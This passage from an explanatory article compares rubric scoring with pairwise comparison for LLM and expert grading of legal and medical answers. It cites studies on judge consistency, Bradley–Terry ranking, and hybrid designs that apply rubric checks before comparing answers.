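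The prompts used to create the levels raised or lowered all six dimensions together, but a real memo can be thorough and still imprecise. Yang and colleagues therefore generated answers that were stronger on some dimensions than others and had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs. Comparisons still did better, matching the intended order 58% of the time, against 45% for rubric scores. No attorneys judged these mixed answers.

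### Were the rubrics at fault?

The rubrics may have mostly tested whether an answer covered a point, when the answers differed in how well they covered it. That would explain why, when attorneys scored two answers of different quality, both got the same points on about three-quarters of the criteria. For example, a perfunctory BRCA1 answer and a thoughtful one could both meet the criterion "looks for a way to protect the sister that intrudes less on the patient".

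Penalties explain some of the LLM judges' poor results. GPT-5.4 gave better answers more positive points, with averages of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 for the three levels from intermediate to excellent. But it also deducted more from them for faults such as invented or irrelevant content, with averages of 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points, which cancelled the gain. Without the deductions, its average score for the excellent answers was higher than for the intermediate ones in 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Removing the deductions changed the attorneys' results very little.

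Those deductions may have been deserved. The label "excellent" describes the instruction the model received, and a longer answer has more room for mistakes. If some of the "excellent" answers contained more errors, the deductions were correct and the intended order was wrong.

Results differed on real exams. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) found that marks from an LLM with a detailed rubric correlated with the human grader's at up to 0.93. According to Nagl, the study covered four US law school finals, and using the rubric to compare answers in pairs added nothing. But the standard was the professor's own grades, which were probably based on the same rubric. This favours rubrics, much as *JudgmentBench*'s levels may have favoured comparisons.

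### When a forced choice helps an LLM judge

Comparing two answers can reveal differences that are lost in scoring, because LLM judges often give different answers the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and two answers to the same prompt got identical scores 67% of the time. When it compared answers directly, it almost always chose one, and its choices were more accurate.

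But a judge that has to choose will pick a winner even when the answers are equally good. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on pairs whose scores differed by an average of only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. The models still picked winners, and often picked the other answer when asked again. Irrelevant features can also influence judges more in a comparison. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that adding a distracting feature to an answer changed the judges' preference more often when they compared answers than when they scored each one separately.

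A judge's preferences can be inconsistent across pairs. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports cases where a judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent such a cycle because it gives each answer a single score. If the three preferences were equally strong, all three answers would get the same score.

### What a winner doesn't show

A comparison doesn't show which check an answer failed. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that you can use rubric verdicts on two answers to work out which did better, but you can't recover the verdicts from that preference. If B beats C, the doctor doesn't learn that B is consistent or that both answers have the wrong risk figure.

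The scale has no pass mark either. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two strengths, so three poor answers could get the same scores as three good ones. An answer's score also depends on which other answers are in the comparison. Without answer A in the example, B's strength would rise from 0 to 0.35. B would then come first, even though it would fail a gate on the risk figure.

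For Nagl, these are reasons to use comparisons for ranking models but not for grading exams. German law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade, which a bare preference between two answers does not provide.

Comparison may be especially risky for ethics. Suppose one answer makes a good case for telling the sister and another makes an equally good case for respecting the refusal. Both would pass a rubric criterion that accepts either conclusion, but a grader who has to pick one can most easily break the tie with personal opinion. Comparing only answers that reach the same conclusion would avoid this, but it couldn't rank answers that reach different ones.

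### Designs that keep both

The simplest fix is to let graders reject an answer as well as choose between two. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) had 16 US law professors make 2,918 comparisons of short answers to students' contract law questions. The professors chose the answer they would rather give a student and could flag any answer as harmful to learning. Answers by two AI systems beat the professors' own answers in 75% of comparisons and were flagged less often (3.5% compared with 12.1%).

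The flags can identify harm that the win rate misses, since one of two harmful answers would still win. But an answer can win without a flag and still be mediocre. Salinas and colleagues acknowledge that the AI answers may have been merely "good enough".

Another option is to include an answer of known standard in the comparisons. If specialists agreed that a certain BRCA1 answer only just deserved to pass, its strength could serve as the pass mark for the others. A grader could also give a reason on each criterion for placing another answer above or below that answer. Nagl notes that nobody has tested comparisons that combine a known answer with such reasons.

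Graders can also compare the answers separately on each check. Raters in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) chose which of two medical answers showed better reasoning, which left out more important information and which was more likely to cause harm. The physicians in Real-POCQi also made a separate choice on each dimension. *ConRub-Med* (2026) gives an LLM judge a list of medical criteria and asks it to choose "A", "B" or "same" on each before naming an overall winner. *ConRub-Med* runs the comparison twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and accepts a preference only if both runs agree. "Same" includes cases where both answers are wrong in the same way, so answers B and C would tie on the risk figure and the result wouldn't show that both had failed.

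The overall winner then depends on how the judge combines the checks. Picking the answer that wins more checks can go wrong, as three invented answers show.

| | Facts | Ethics | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Answer Y | Worst | Best | Middle |
| Answer Z | Middle | Worst | Best |

Suppose a judge compares three answers and finds that Y beats X on ethics and logic, Z beats Y on facts and logic, and X beats Z on facts and ethics. Each answer loses to another by two checks to one, so counting the checks won gives no ranking, even though the judge has made no mistake. Building a separate scale for each check and adding the three with fixed weights avoids this cycle. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) describes a method of this kind from education research, in which assessors compare work on each learning outcome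 separately.

The closest test of separate comparisons comes from programming. In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) had a model predict which of two pieces of code people preferred, or whether they considered the two equal.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Score each piece on a list of criteria, then compare the scores | 47.5–50.3% |
| Compare the two pieces once, overall | 60.4% |
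| Compare them on each criterion, then decide | 61.8% |
| The full system | 66.3% |

Comparing two answers on each criterion worked much better than scoring each answer separately, but hardly better than making one overall comparison. The full system also splits criteria that end in a tie, discards verdicts that change with the order of the answers, and uses guidance drawn from earlier human choices. A language model wrote the criteria, and the results were again judged against a set of preferences, so the test provides little evidence about expert rubrics.

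No study seems to have tested comparing long answers separately on facts, ethics and logic. For a case like BRCA1, the two methods could be combined. A rubric would first rule out answers that get the risk figure wrong, like B and C, and specialists would then compare how well the remaining answers weigh confidentiality against harm. A test of this design would need answers of similar length, and pairs in which the better-argued answer reaches the conclusion the grader disagrees with.
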